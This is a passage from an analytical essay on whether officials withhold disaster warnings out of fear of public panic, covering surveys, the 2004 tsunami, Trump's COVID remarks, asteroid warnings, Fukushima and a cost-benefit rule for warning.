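A more serious objection is that people can do great harm together without panicking. Johnson attributes selfish behaviour in crowds to what he calls unregulated competition. He argues that people turn aggressive when they come to believe that the ordinary rules of civility no longer apply and everyone may compete for advantage, which does not require a loss of reason. One of his three cases was the run on Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati in 1985.

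A run can ruin a bank even if everyone queues calmly. Suppose 1,000 people have each deposited $1,000. The bank holds $100,000 in cash and has lent out the other $900,000, so it can cover every deposit as long as the borrowers have time to repay. Then a rumour leads all the depositors to ask for their money on the same morning. To pay them, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, and buyers offer only 80 cents in the dollar. The sale raises $720,000, which together with the cash pays the first 820 people in full and leaves nothing for the last 180. A depositor who believes the others will come is therefore right to come early, even if she knows the rumour is false.

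Panic buying works in a similar way. A shortage like that of toilet paper in early 2020 can happen without hoarders, though observers naturally suspected them. A shop with 1,000 regular customers who each buy one pack every two weeks sells about 500 packs a week and might stock 600. If every household decides in the same week to keep one spare pack at home, customers want 1,500 packs and the shop is 900 short. Keeping one spare pack is a sensible precaution before a lockdown, but the bare shelves then give everyone else a reason to buy as soon as the next delivery comes.

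Fear that spreads by rumour may start such a rush, and some people in it may behave badly. But calming people would not solve the problem, because each person is responding correctly to what the others are likely to do.

Researchers who write that panic is rare therefore mean only that people in danger seldom abandon or trample others out of fear. The evidence for this is good in disasters that affect whole communities, and thinner but still supportive in packed buildings. The claim does not cover bank runs and shortages. Nor does it mean that every announcement to a dense crowd is safe, because people who leave in an orderly way can still die at a locked gate. Each of these dangers has remedies other than silence. Governments can guarantee deposits, shopkeepers can limit purchases, and stadium staff can open more gates before telling people to leave.

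## Why officials withhold warnings

Even if panic is rare, officials may still expect it and withhold warnings for that reason. Surveys show fairly well what officials expect. Evidence of why they withhold warnings has to come from particular cases, and in most of those they had several motives at once.

### What officials believe about panic

The highest figures come from Israel. For *Unraveling myths*, Alkalai Tavori and Adini surveyed 516 first responders (police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff) and 504 members of the public in early 2024. The table shows the share who agreed highly or very highly with each statement.

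| Statement | First responders | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Panic is common during disasters | 90.1 per cent | 83.7 per cent |
| A bomb alert causes panic | 92.4 per cent | 83.9 per cent |
| A fire alert causes panic | 81.6 per cent | 80.8 per cent |
| Panic spreads rapidly during disasters | 75.4 per cent | 77.0 per cent |
| Minimal information reduces panic | 62.4 per cent | 58.1 per cent |
| Disasters amplify solidarity | 84.5 per cent | 74.8 per cent |

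The gaps on fire alerts, the spread of panic and minimal information are small enough to be due to chance. Responders were clearly more likely than the public to think panic common, although 69 per cent of them had direct experience of disasters, compared with 16.5 per cent of the public. Most responders also believed that disasters bring people together, so they did not see the public simply as a mob.

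The questionnaire probably pushed the figures up, because respondents had to think of emergencies with "only limited time to flee", close to the conditions in which researchers do expect panic. Many respondents may also have used "panic" to mean only fear. The survey took place less than four months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the responders were not a random sample, because colleagues passed the link to one another.

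Professionals elsewhere were more sceptical. British police officers and safety professionals neither agreed nor disagreed that crowds panic in emergencies. In Japan, *Disaster myths among disaster response professionals and the source of such misconceptions* (Nogami, 2018) compared 401 municipal government professionals, just over half of whom had responded to a disaster, with 600 lay people. Both groups believed to some extent in five common myths, including panic and looting. According to Alkalai Tavori and Adini, the professionals believed in panic slightly less than the public did. Nogami's survey used a five-point scale of agreement, so its results cannot be compared directly with the Israeli percentages.

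Alkalai Tavori and Adini also describe a survey of 1,006 Berlin residents by Lorenz, Schulze and Voss. Of those surveyed, 62.3 per cent expected most people to panic in a disaster, but no more than 11 per cent expected to panic themselves. Some no doubt underestimated their own likelihood of panicking. German fire and Red Cross staff in the same project thought panic was rare but could spread from person to person, and they still planned for it.

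Belief in panic does not always make people favour secrecy. All five groups in the British survey by Drury and colleagues disagreed, on average, with restricting information in an emergency. The police disagreed most, averaging 2.76 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and football stewards least, averaging 3.75. Across the whole sample, however, people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict information. This belief accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in support for restriction, which is a moderately strong link, but a general distrust of crowds could produce both attitudes.

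The British and Israeli results may be compatible, because the Israeli statement was about the effect of giving minimal information and the British one was about what officials ought to do. About six in ten Israeli respondents thought that minimal information reduces panic. A firefighter may agree and still think that people have a right to know. The British police also agreed both that crowds exaggerate a threat and that people underestimate danger, and an officer thinking of the second belief has a reason to say more.

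The claim that officials expect the public to panic is largely right for emergency services, though it varies between countries. But hardly any of these respondents decide whether to warn a nation. The evidence about prime ministers, heads of weather services and directors of power companies is mostly what they have said and written.

### Elite panic

In *Elites and Panic*, the sociologists Clarke and Chess (2008) observed that people almost always attribute panic to the general public. They proposed also looking at those in authority, who may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. They drew partly on their own research into the 2001 attacks in which someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. They called their argument "evocative, not definitive", but few people who use the phrase "elite panic" repeat that caution.

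Of the three possibilities, the fear of panic bears most directly on withholding warnings. *Elite Panic, Japan* (Nogami, 2018) combines this fear with the idea of officials themselves panicking. It defines elite panic as an inappropriate response to a disaster by people or organisations in authority "who panic about the possibility of panic" among the public.

Writers on elite panic often mean harsher conduct than withholding warnings. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, Mayor Eugene Schmitz authorised the killing of looters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Drury and colleagues, exaggerated beliefs about looting served to justify a military response when survivors needed a humanitarian one. These were serious errors, but neither is panic in the strict sense. "Elite panic" works well as a name for officials' fear of the public, but as a description of their state of mind,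 it uses "panic" much more loosely than disaster researchers do when they describe crowds.

The belief in panic became more popular again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though people in the World Trade Center had behaved well. In *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, Tierney (2003) thought the belief lasted and revived because it suited organisations that wanted more influence over how the United States manages crises at home, including the information technology industry, the intelligence and defence establishment, and security think tanks. The belief implies that the public is too fragile to help protect itself, so experts have to plan without it.

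Such motives are easier to allege than to show. An organisation can gain from a belief and still hold it honestly, as a fire brigade does when it tells people that fires are dangerous. Tierney herself wrote that these organisations generally did not know the research on disasters, so ignorance is also a good explanation.

The surveys allow a rough check of whether people believe in panic because it gives them control. If they do, those with the most control to gain should believe in it most. Israeli responders were about six percentage points more likely than the public to believe that panic is common, but in Britain and Japan the professionals believed in it less than the public did. British football stewards, who work part-time and have little authority to expand, believed in it more than the police did. Members of the British public were also keener than the police to leave emergencies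 entirely to the experts, so officials who want control may not have to persuade the public to give it to them.

A narrower version of Tierney's argument is still plausible. Self-interest may explain which beliefs an organisation writes into its plans and budget requests, whoever held them first. Establishing this would require internal papers showing that an agency knew the research and set it aside. The essayist Rebecca Solnit went much further without such papers. In an interview in Boing Boing's *Elite panic* (2013), she said that elites tend to see human nature as selfish and monstrous, and that she sometimes thinks this is their own nature. She presented this as a hunch, and records of officials' decisions probably could not test it.

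### Other reasons for silence

Uncertainty is probably the most common reason to withhold a warning, and often the most honest. Suppose one in ten undersea earthquakes of a certain size sends a dangerous wave ashore. A forecaster who warns every time will be wrong nine times out of ten, and the public will blame her. If she waits until a tide gauge confirms the wave, she will almost never be wrong, but people on the nearest beach may have only minutes to escape. Waiting is therefore safer for her reputation, even when it puts the public at greater risk.

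She may also fear the cry-wolf effect, a reasonable worry where alarms are as frequent as American tornado warnings.

Embarrassment can keep people quiet even when they have no stake in the danger. In *Tsunami Risk Communication*, the risk-communication consultants Lanard and Sandman (2005) suggest that experts around the Indian Ocean and the Pacific may have feared for their jobs or their dignity on the morning of the 2004 tsunami. Lanard and Sandman also wonder whether journalists held back a warning because it had no official source. Some experts who knew of the danger could not work out whom to tell, which is different from deciding to say nothing.

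Officials and companies also have a financial motive to withhold warnings, which can empty hotels, stop exports or bring down a share price. A company that announces a hazard may also give future claimants proof that it knew, so its lawyers have reason to advise silence. Governments may keep a danger secret because a warning would show an enemy what their sensors can detect, and companies may do so to keep competitors from learning about a process.

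Police investigations can also lead officials to withhold warnings. In NOW Toronto's *Other side of anthrax*, published during the 2001 attacks, the biosecurity expert Tara O'Toole accepted that investigators normally withhold information about a crime, but she thought the anthrax letters were an exception because people desperately needed the information. Other researchers said off the record that everyone at the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, was terrified of talking. O'Toole believed the public was already panicking and saw that as a reason to tell people more.

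### Telling a reason from a pretext

Because these motives overlap, an official who cites fear of panic may be giving the real reason, one reason among several, or an excuse. Two questions help to distinguish these cases.

Two questions help in judging whether officials withheld a warning because they feared panic. One is when anybody first mentioned panic. A memo, email or recording from before the decision is much better evidence than an interview after the disaster, when officials have reputations to defend. The other is who gained from the silence. If an agency had nothing to lose by speaking, fear of panic becomes a more likely explanation. If the agency was also protecting its budget or local hotels, it might have kept quiet even if it fully trusted the public to stay calm.

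The answers to these two questions are not conclusive. Officials may leave something out of the minutes because everyone in the room took it for granted, and they may cite panic in a memo because it sounds more acceptable than concern about tourism.

Knowing who else was not told also helps explain why a warning was withheld. Managers who announce a fire in code tell the staff but not the public, which is consistent with fear of panic. By Clarke's account, the utility at Three Mile Island withheld information from government officials too. Fear of public panic explains that only if the company expected those officials to pass the news on. The same questions apply to any organisation that knows of a danger, whether it runs reactors or trains AI systems.

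One American case seems to support the theory better. Drury and colleagues cite the journalist Amanda Ripley's claim that the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted advice on preparing for chemical and biological attacks because it feared the public would panic. The agency had no accident of its own to hide and no obvious income to protect, though it may have worried that the advice would help attackers. The claim would be stronger if the agency's own documents supported it.

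### The Thai meteorologists

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. Three days later, Amy Kazmin reported in the *Financial Times* (quoted by Lanard and Sandman) that Thailand's meteorological department had known of the earthquake by 8:10 a.m., about an hour before the first waves arrived. Its staff discussed whether the earthquake might disturb the sea. They had no proof that a tsunami was coming, and they issued no national warning.

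Sumalee Prachuab, a seismologist at the department, gave Kazmin two reasons. It was very difficult to know which undersea earthquakes would cause a tsunami, and if the department warned of a possible one, "people will panic very much". She stated the avoid-panic theory as plainly as any official has, but she was speaking after the disaster, when the department had strong reason to defend its actions.

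Kazmin's account of the decision differs slightly from the seismologist's. She wrote that the department was afraid of being "accused of spreading panic" and of harming tourism if no wave came. An official can fear that accusation without expecting the public to panic. Some years earlier the department had handed out pamphlets about tsunamis around the southern resorts, so it was willing to tell people about the danger in general. It seems to have been afraid of giving a specific warning that might turn out wrong.

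Lanard and Sandman treat fear of panic as a major reason for the silence and conclude that the myth of panic killed people. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that fear of panic was probably one of the department's reasons, because a department that expected calm might still have waited for proof. Lanard and Sandman add that Thai officials had earlier played down terrorism and covered up bird flu outbreaks for fear of panic. Those dangers also threatened tourism or poultry exports, so these cases don't show which motive the officials acted on.

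Officials might come to believe in panic without seeing any, as the days after the tsunami show. On 30 December the Indian government warned that aftershocks could bring another tsunami, and thousands of people moved to higher ground, with some jostling and a few traffic accidents. No wave came, and news reports called the response panic. Lanard and Sandman point out that moving was sensible four days after a tsunami, and that officials who had stayed silent on the 26th could now feel vindicated.

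### Trump's remark to Woodward

On 7 February 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview for a book, that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. In public, he wrote on 24 February that the virus was very much under control in the United States, and said three days later that it would disappear. On 19 March he told Woodward on tape, "I wanted to always play it down", and that he still liked to because he did not want to create a panic. The public heard the recordings in September.

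Trump gave his explanation on the recordings in the first weeks of the American epidemic, about six months before he had to defend the remark, so they are better evidence than the interview in Thailand. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives and said only later that he had meant to avoid panic.

Trump was nevertheless speaking to an author whose book would help to shape his reputation. By 19 March he had declared a national emergency, and critics were already attacking his earlier assurances. He also stood to gain from calm, because he was seeking re-election that November and often cited rising share prices as proof of his success. In his message of 24 February, he went straight from the virus to the stock market, which he said was starting to look very good.

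When Trump spoke of panic, he may have meant panic among investors, shoppers or people fleeing cities. A sell-off, like a bank run, can happen without panic in the strict sense, and a president could reasonably expect one. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021), an essay on the early pandemic, argues that leaders' fears proved unfounded because lockdowns in China, Europe and the United States brought plenty of fear but no looting or unrest. This is a fair reply to a leader who feared riots, but a weaker one to a leader who feared falling markets or empty shelves, since both occurred. The tapes show that Trump knowingly played down the danger and said at the time that he did so to avoid panic, but not that he would have spoken more frankly if he had expected calm.

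### Flying saucers and the Brookings report

Many people who believe governments hide evidence of aliens say officials do so because they fear public panic. These believers often cite two American documents from the early Cold War.

The older one comes from the Robertson Panel, a group of scientists led by the physicist H. P. Robertson that the CIA asked to assess reports of flying saucers. A CIA officer, Durant (1953), recorded its discussions of 14 to 18 January in *Report of Meetings of the Office of Scientific Intelligence Scientific Advisory Panel*. The panel concluded that most sightings were of ordinary objects and that further study could probably explain the rest. It recommended a public education campaign to reduce interest in the subject, and suggested that the authorities monitor civilian saucer groups.

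The panel feared that a flood of false reports could swamp the air defence system at a critical moment, much as calls had swamped police switchboards in New Jersey in 1938. Its members also worried that an enemy could use saucer stories as propaganda to provoke hysterical behaviour and distrust of the authorities. These fears about the public's reaction were recorded at the time, which is the kind of evidence the Thai case lacks.

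But as far as the panel's members knew, there were no alien visitors to conceal. Even Ufologie, a website that reads Durant's report as the organisation of a cover-up, concedes that it is an open question whether the panel sincerely thought the saucers unreal. If it did, the proposed campaign was a manipulative attempt to correct what its members saw as a mistake. The government did withhold the panel's report, which stayed secret until the summer of 1966, according to a passage from a later official study reproduced in RR0's *The Robertson Panel*. Those thirteen years of secrecy gave believers reasonable grounds for suspicion, whatever the report contained.

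Nobody hid the second document. In December 1960, *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs* (Michael, 1960) set out research that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought NASA might commission. One short section dealt with the discovery of extraterrestrial life. Substrate Hub's *Brookings Report*, a page on a UFO website, calls it NASA's "Don't Tell Them" recommendation and describes the key passage as buried where most people would never read it.

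*Brookings Report, 1960* (Ridge, 2006) notes that Brookings released Michael's report on 14 December 1960 and that the *New York Times* quoted its remarks about alien life the next day. The House of Representatives' science committee published the 1961 edition. Michael's team proposed studying under what circumstances, and to what end, leaders might present a discovery of alien life to the public or withhold it. The team therefore regarded withholding as an option, but proposing the question did not amount to recommending secrecy, and no such discovery had been made.

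## The costs and benefits of withholding a warning

Panic is rare, but warnings can do harm in other ways, so the Brookings team's question of when to withhold a discovery still deserves an answer. A warning may be false, or it may send people into a worse danger than the one they leave. Sometimes nobody can act on it.

### When silence may be right

Silence is easiest to justify when the details would help an attacker. Someone who finds a security flaw in a hospital's drug pumps will usually tell the manufacturer first and publish only after the company has had time to repair it, because announcing the flaw at once would endanger patients. The silence is temporary, and the people who can fix the flaw know about it. If criminals are already using the flaw, the argument fails, because secrecy then hides it only from nurses and patients.

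Officials can also reasonably hold back a warning that is probably false, at least while they check it. Around 2000, newspapers repeatedly announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth, and new observations then ruled it out. According to AFP's *Worried asteroid-watchers wrangle over alert system* (2003), this happened so often that the story of the boy who cried wolf had become required reading for astronomers. *Whom should we call?* (Milani and Valsecchi, 2015) describes the main monitoring centres' policy of publishing all reliable impact predictions, but verifying the most serious ones before publishing them. A short delay does almost no harm when the possible impact is decades away, but it could lead to thousands of deaths if a tsunami will arrive in an hour.

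A third reason for silence is that acting on a warning can be dangerous. Moving patients out of intensive care may kill some who would have survived there. Officials can advise against moving such patients, but they can't be sure that everyone will listen. At Three Mile Island in 1979, far more people left than the governor had asked to leave. An official who expects the same response may fear that even a limited warning will lead hospitals to evacuate when they should stay open.

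### The asteroid that nobody can stop

At a scientific meeting in Denver in February 2003, Geoffrey Sommer of the Rand Corporation, an American think tank, argued for silence about any asteroid large enough to cause extinction that nobody could deflect or escape. The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* quotes him as saying that in such a case "ignorance for the populace is bliss". A warning could not reduce the damage from the impact, and would only add the harm from whatever people and governments did in the meantime.

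This argument does not depend on panic in the strict sense. People might stop going to work or planting crops, and billions would live in dread. Some people in Hawaii had lasting symptoms of traumatic stress after a false missile alert that was corrected in only 38 minutes, so months of waiting for certain death could do great harm.

But Sommer counted a warning as useful only if it reduced the damage, and people may want one even when it can't. Many patients with an incurable illness want to know so that they can say goodbye, settle a quarrel or stop saving for a pension. Other people would rather not know, and a public announcement would give them no choice. Neither preference obviously outweighs the other, but an official can't assume everyone would prefer not to know.

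Sommer also went beyond the case of certain extinction, saying that a problem with high uncertainty offered an opportunity to "spin the problem to avoid global panic". If the impact is uncertain, though, it is useful to observe the asteroid. Milani and Valsecchi explain that astronomers all over the world have to contribute observations before anyone can tell whether an object will hit and how much damage it would do. If they know only how bright it is, its diameter may be uncertain by a factor of 2.5 and its mass by a factor of about 20. An official who kept quiet in the belief that an impact would kill everyone might therefore be wrong about the asteroid's size, and so about whether anyone could survive.

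Secrecy is also impractical because so many observers are needed and no single organisation controls them. Milani and Valsecchi warn that attempts at secrecy would encourage conspiracy theories. In October 2008 astronomers discovered a very small asteroid, 2008 TC3, 21 hours before it struck. Many of them announced the impact independently, and an airline pilot saw the explosion. A government that wanted to hide a larger impact would have to silence all such people within hours.

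At the same meeting, the disaster sociologist Clarke argued that people can follow plans even in extreme calamities, and that officials who withhold information for fear of hysteria may lose the trust on which those plans depend (SpaceDaily, *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact*, 2003). His example was an asteroid that falls into the ocean and sends a huge wave towards the coasts, where people could escape by moving inland. Sommer had ruled out escape, so the example does not answer him, but it shows that his case is narrow, since smaller and more survivable impacts are far more likely. Dye (2003) reports in *The Time Is Now* that Sommer's remarks angered so many people that he stopped giving interviews on the subject.

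In his doctoral dissertation, Sommer (2004) built a cost-benefit model that included the social costs of false alarms. He used it to test a policy of reassuring the public by demonstrating that an asteroid can be deflected. NASA gave such a demonstration in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. If deflection works, there are fewer asteroids about which nothing can be done, which weakens the case for secrecy.

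### A rule for deciding

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Officials should warn if

p × L > H

where p is the probability of the danger, L is the loss that protective action would avert, and H is the harm that the warning itself would do. In Sommer's extreme case L is zero, so any harm at all is a reason for silence. When an attacker could use the details, H is large. When a warning is probably false, p is small.

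Suppose scientists think there is a 10 per cent chance that a volcano will erupt this week above a town of 20,000 people. (These numbers are all invented.) An eruption would kill 500 people if officials gave no warning. If they gave one, 12,000 people would leave, which would prevent 300 of those deaths. The warning would therefore avert 30 deaths on average (0.10 × 300). But the evacuation would kill three people through road accidents and the strain of moving the sick. A false alarm might also make people slower to leave next time, which adds two deaths on average. Officials should give the warning because it would avert 30 deaths and cause five.

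Withholding the warning would be the better choice only if panic killed more than 25 people per evacuation on average, or about one in every 480 of those who left. If panic broke out in one such evacuation in twenty, it would have to kill 500 people each time to reach that average, as many as the eruption. The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, keeping everything else the same.

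| Chance of eruption | Deaths averted on average | Panic deaths needed to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 90 | more than 85 |
| 10 per cent | 30 | more than 25 |
| 5 per cent | 15 | more than 10 |
| 2 per cent | 6 | more than 1 |
| 1 per cent | 3 | none, since the harm is already greater |

If the probability of disaster is 1 per cent, officials should not order an evacuation even if everyone would stay calm. At 2 per cent, a single bad road accident could make an evacuation do more harm than good. Officials therefore have good reason to hesitate when the probability is low, though usually more because of false alarms and the risks of moving people than because of panic. They can also send a milder message, telling residents to pack a bag and learn the route out. This does very little harm, so it is justified at a much lower probability than an order to leave.

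Officials often prefer to wait until they are sure. Suppose the scientists would know for certain in one more day whether the volcano was going to erupt. Waiting would avoid a false alarm and an unnecessary evacuation. But if only half the 300 lives could still be saved by then, waiting would save about 15 people on average, compared with a net 25 for warning now. Waiting is better only if at least 85 per cent of the 300 could still be saved a day later, which is unlikely in a town with one road out.

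The rule is harder to apply when the losses are of different kinds. According to a SpaceNews report on a meeting of social scientists, a long advance warning of an asteroid could give planners time to prepare but also slow the economy. Weighing these effects means deciding how much lost income is worth a life. Boslough (2019) notes a deeper disagreement, in which some people consider weighing costs against probable benefits too restrictive when the future of the planet is at stake. They would accept costs larger than the probability-weighted benefit.

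Officials may also weigh the costs and benefits dishonestly or carelessly. Sommer complained that analysts often treat uncertain costs as if they did not exist. He meant the costs of warnings, but officials can also overlook the harm done by silence, such as distrust, which may take years to appear. He also thought that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them. By the same reasoning, people who would benefit from silence should not decide whether to withhold a warning.

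### What Japan withheld in 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The official inquiries into the accident contain evidence both for withholding warnings and for giving them.

The National Diet of Japan's *Official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that only 20 per cent of people in the plant's host town knew of the accident at 9:23 p.m., when the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave. Most people within ten kilometres heard at 5:44 the next morning, when the government extended the order to them. Few received any explanation. Many expected to be away for a few days and took almost nothing. A resident of Okuma told the commission that a single word about a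 nuclear plant would have been enough for people to react reasonably, pack their valuables and lock their houses.

The best-known failure concerned a computer system called SPEEDI, which forecasts how radioactive material will spread. Its forecasts normally use data on how much the reactor is releasing, but the earthquake had cut the links that carried this data. The operators instead assumed a small constant release and calculated which way the wind would carry it. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations said in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) that these rough forecasts could have helped local governments and residents choose a better evacuation route and direction. The Diet's commission, however, judged SPEEDI's output too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones without the missing data. Both can be right, because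 people choosing between two roads need to know only which way the wind is blowing.

The public did not see the SPEEDI results until 23 March. By then about half the residents of the town of Namie had fled to places with high levels of radiation. A resident of Minamisoma told the Diet's commission that, as they understood it, the government had kept the forecasts back to prevent a panic. According to the government's committee, however, neither the emergency headquarters nor the nuclear regulator had thought of using the forecasts, and from 16 March it was unclear whether the science ministry or the Nuclear Safety Commission was responsible for them. Withholding information can therefore do harm even when nobody has decided to deceive the public.

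It is uncertain how much exposure the forecasts would have prevented. One Namie resident took shelter in the district of Tsushima on 12 March, but the plant's largest release came on the 15th. A forecast from the 12th would probably not have shown where the wind would blow three days later, but with a forecast on the 15th, people in the path of the release could have known to move on. The clearest failure was the government's delay after the results of 23 March showed high radiation in some places outside the evacuation zone. It took about another month to move the people who lived there. They would not have had to rush, so fear of panic is an especially poor excuse.

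Estimated doses were mostly low. The National Diet of Japan's commission cites figures for about 14,000 residents of three badly affected towns and villages in the first four months. Fewer than 1% received 10 millisieverts or more from outside the body. An abdominal CT scan delivers roughly 10 millisieverts. The figures exclude radioactive material that people breathed in or swallowed. Even so, in the rule's terms, L was smaller for most residents than they had reason to fear at the time.

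### The word "meltdown" and the worst case

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), softened what it said about the reactors. Its vice-president, Sakae Muto, spoke of a "possibility of meltdown" until 14 March. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company's president, Masataka Shimizu, then used a public relations official to relay an instruction during a press conference not to say "core meltdown". For the next two months TEPCO said the reactors had "core damage".

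*TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'* reports that TEPCO's own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of the fuel. Staff could have established within three days that this had happened by following the manual. Lawyers whom TEPCO hired to investigate reported in June 2016 that Shimizu had acted under alleged pressure from the prime minister's office. Fox News' *Utility head blamed for late mention of Fukushima 'meltdown'* (2016) reports that Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman during the accident, denied this. The lawyers also found that the delay had broken no law. Fear of panic may have been behind the instruction, but TEPCO also faced enormous claims for damages, which gave it other reasons to prefer the milder phrase.

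The choice of word probably mattered less to residents' safety than what they were told to do. On 12 March, two days before Shimizu's instruction, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. But people farther away were deciding for themselves whether to go, while Edano repeated that the radiation would have no immediate effect on their health. A resident of Minamisoma told the Diet's commission that this phrase had made people there even more afraid, and residents of other towns criticised it too. On the morning of 14 March, about three hours before the Unit 3 building exploded, TEPCO kept quiet about rising pressure in the reactor because the regulator had forbidden it to announce this.

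The government had a better argument for withholding its worst-case scenario. On 25 March Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave Prime Minister Naoto Kan a paper on what might happen if another explosion drove the workers away from the plant. The government might then have to move everyone within 170 kilometres and let people leave voluntarily from as far away as 250 kilometres, an area that included Tokyo. The public learned of the paper only around the end of the year. Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the response to the accident, said that there would have been enough time to evacuate and that publishing the scenario could have caused unnecessary worry.

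If there was time, this is a fair use of the rule. A warning to greater Tokyo could have put hundreds of thousands of people on the roads to avoid something that probably would not happen, and officials could still have warned them later. But the argument assumes that the government would have noticed if the situation got worse and told people promptly, which it had failed to do two weeks earlier. Hospitals around Tokyo would also have needed weeks to plan for moving their patients. The government could have told the hospitals without publishing the whole paper, but so many people would then have known that the information might well have leaked.

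### Deaths from the evacuation

The evacuation killed people who probably would have survived the radiation. Hospitals and nursing homes within 20 kilometres of the plant struggled to find vehicles and places that could take their patients, and 60 patients died in March from complications of the move. International House of Japan (2026) gives a peak of 160,000 evacuees and, by March 2020, 2,301 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture related to the earthquake or the evacuation. The evacuation did not cause all of these deaths, because some of those people would have died from the hardships of the earthquake even if the reactors had survived.

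This is the strongest evidence in the case against issuing an alarm too readily. A frail patient in a solid building would probably have been safer spending a few days indoors with staff and supplies than hours on a bus, but leaving made much more sense for a child playing outside in a contaminated village, so one order could not suit both. Staying indoors could also be hard. On 15 March the government told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to remain indoors, and kept them there for over a week while they ran short of necessities.

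The deaths are much weaker evidence for keeping people ignorant. Part of the harm came from people leaving in a hurry without information. A resident of Tomioka told the Diet's commission that his or her parents had left their medical records at home and that the parents' condition had worsened during the evacuation. Fewer than 15 per cent of the residents surveyed had had any training in evacuating after a nuclear accident, and fewer than 10 per cent had been told that one was possible.

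Officials had chosen that ignorance years earlier. In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began to revise its guidelines for nuclear disasters to meet new international standards. It worried that extra precautions would alarm residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe, and might lead them to oppose a project to use plutonium fuel. The revision was still unfinished when the accident happened in 2011. The commission had avoided some worry and controversy, but as a result the evacuation took place without proper plans for the sick.

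### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid astronomers now publish even small risks. In December 2024 they discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, and soon announced that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Asteroids, xeno-kidneys, planes and H5N1*, a newsletter from the investment firm Lux Capital, gave the chance as 1.9 per cent, up from an earlier estimate of about 1.3 per cent. NASA's figure reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, then fell within a week to a few thousandths of a per cent.

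The rise came mainly from better measurement. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line as long as 100 Earths side by side, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. New observations then shorten the line to 32 Earths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. A few more observations may shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance falls to almost nothing. Anyone who does not know this will find the rise alarming and see the fall as an embarrassing retreat by the astronomers.

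Newspapers reported each revision of the impact probability, and many people joked about it on social media, but no flight or hoarding followed. This is weak evidence about panic, since nobody needs to run from an impact that is almost eight years away and will probably not happen. It is better evidence that officials can publish a low and changing probability without causing disorder. Researchers would have had to survey the same people before and after the episode to learn whether it made them less likely to believe the next announcement.

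The agencies would have gained very little by keeping the asteroid secret. Eight years might be enough to deflect it and would certainly be enough to evacuate a city, so acting on the warning could avert large losses. The announcement did little harm. If the agencies had kept quiet until the chance of impact passed 3 per cent, independent astronomers would probably have published the risk first.

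### Honesty, concealment and trust

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, they presented figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. These were ordinary statistics, so people may react differently when they have to decide whether to leave home.

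A clearer disadvantage of disclosing bad news is that it can make people less likely to follow official advice, though it can also make them more likely to believe the same officials later. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing either, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

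Neither experiment tested what happens when people discover that officials have hidden something. Most of the evidence on that comes from real disasters, which also damage trust themselves. In 2016 TEPCO's later president, Naomi Hirose, said of the company's delay in using the word "meltdown", "I would say it was a coverup" (CTV News, *Japan utility delay in declaring meltdown was coverup*). TEPCO (2016) apologised and promised full and accurate information in future. This was five years after the accident, and there is no way to separate the public's anger about the delay from its anger about the accident.

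Even a small loss of trust can matter as much as a false alarm. In the volcano example, suppose residents learn that officials once hid a danger, so the next warning saves 250 people instead of 300. With a 10 per cent chance of an eruption, the loss of trust causes five more deaths on average, which equals the whole harm of warning them. Officials who count the risk of crying wolf should also count this loss of trust, multiplied by the chance that someone finds out.

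Once people expect concealment, they may see it where there is none. A few weeks after the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Safety Commission published an estimate of how the radioactive plume had spread. The commission had worked backwards from measurements taken over a long period. Many people believed that the estimate came from data the government had ignored or hidden during the accident, and they trusted the government even less. If the government had published its rough forecasts from the first day, it would have found it easier to convince people that it had no better ones.

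## What the public believes about technological catastrophe

The avoid-panic theory depends on the public not knowing about the danger, since silence cannot prevent a fear people already have. Polls make this easy to check for dangers that build up over years. Many people tell pollsters they expect a technology to bring disaster, and then carry on much as before.

### Nuclear war and the year 2000

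During the Cold War, officials openly warned Americans that a nuclear war could kill them. Schools drilled children in taking cover under their desks, and in July 1961 President Kennedy said on television that families needed to know what to do in a nuclear attack. At tense moments, majorities told Gallup that they expected another world war. Interest in home fallout shelters rose after Kennedy's speech, but few households built one, and people continued to take out mortgages and have children.

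They may still have believed their answers. A family could not prevent a war, and a shelter was expensive and might not save them.

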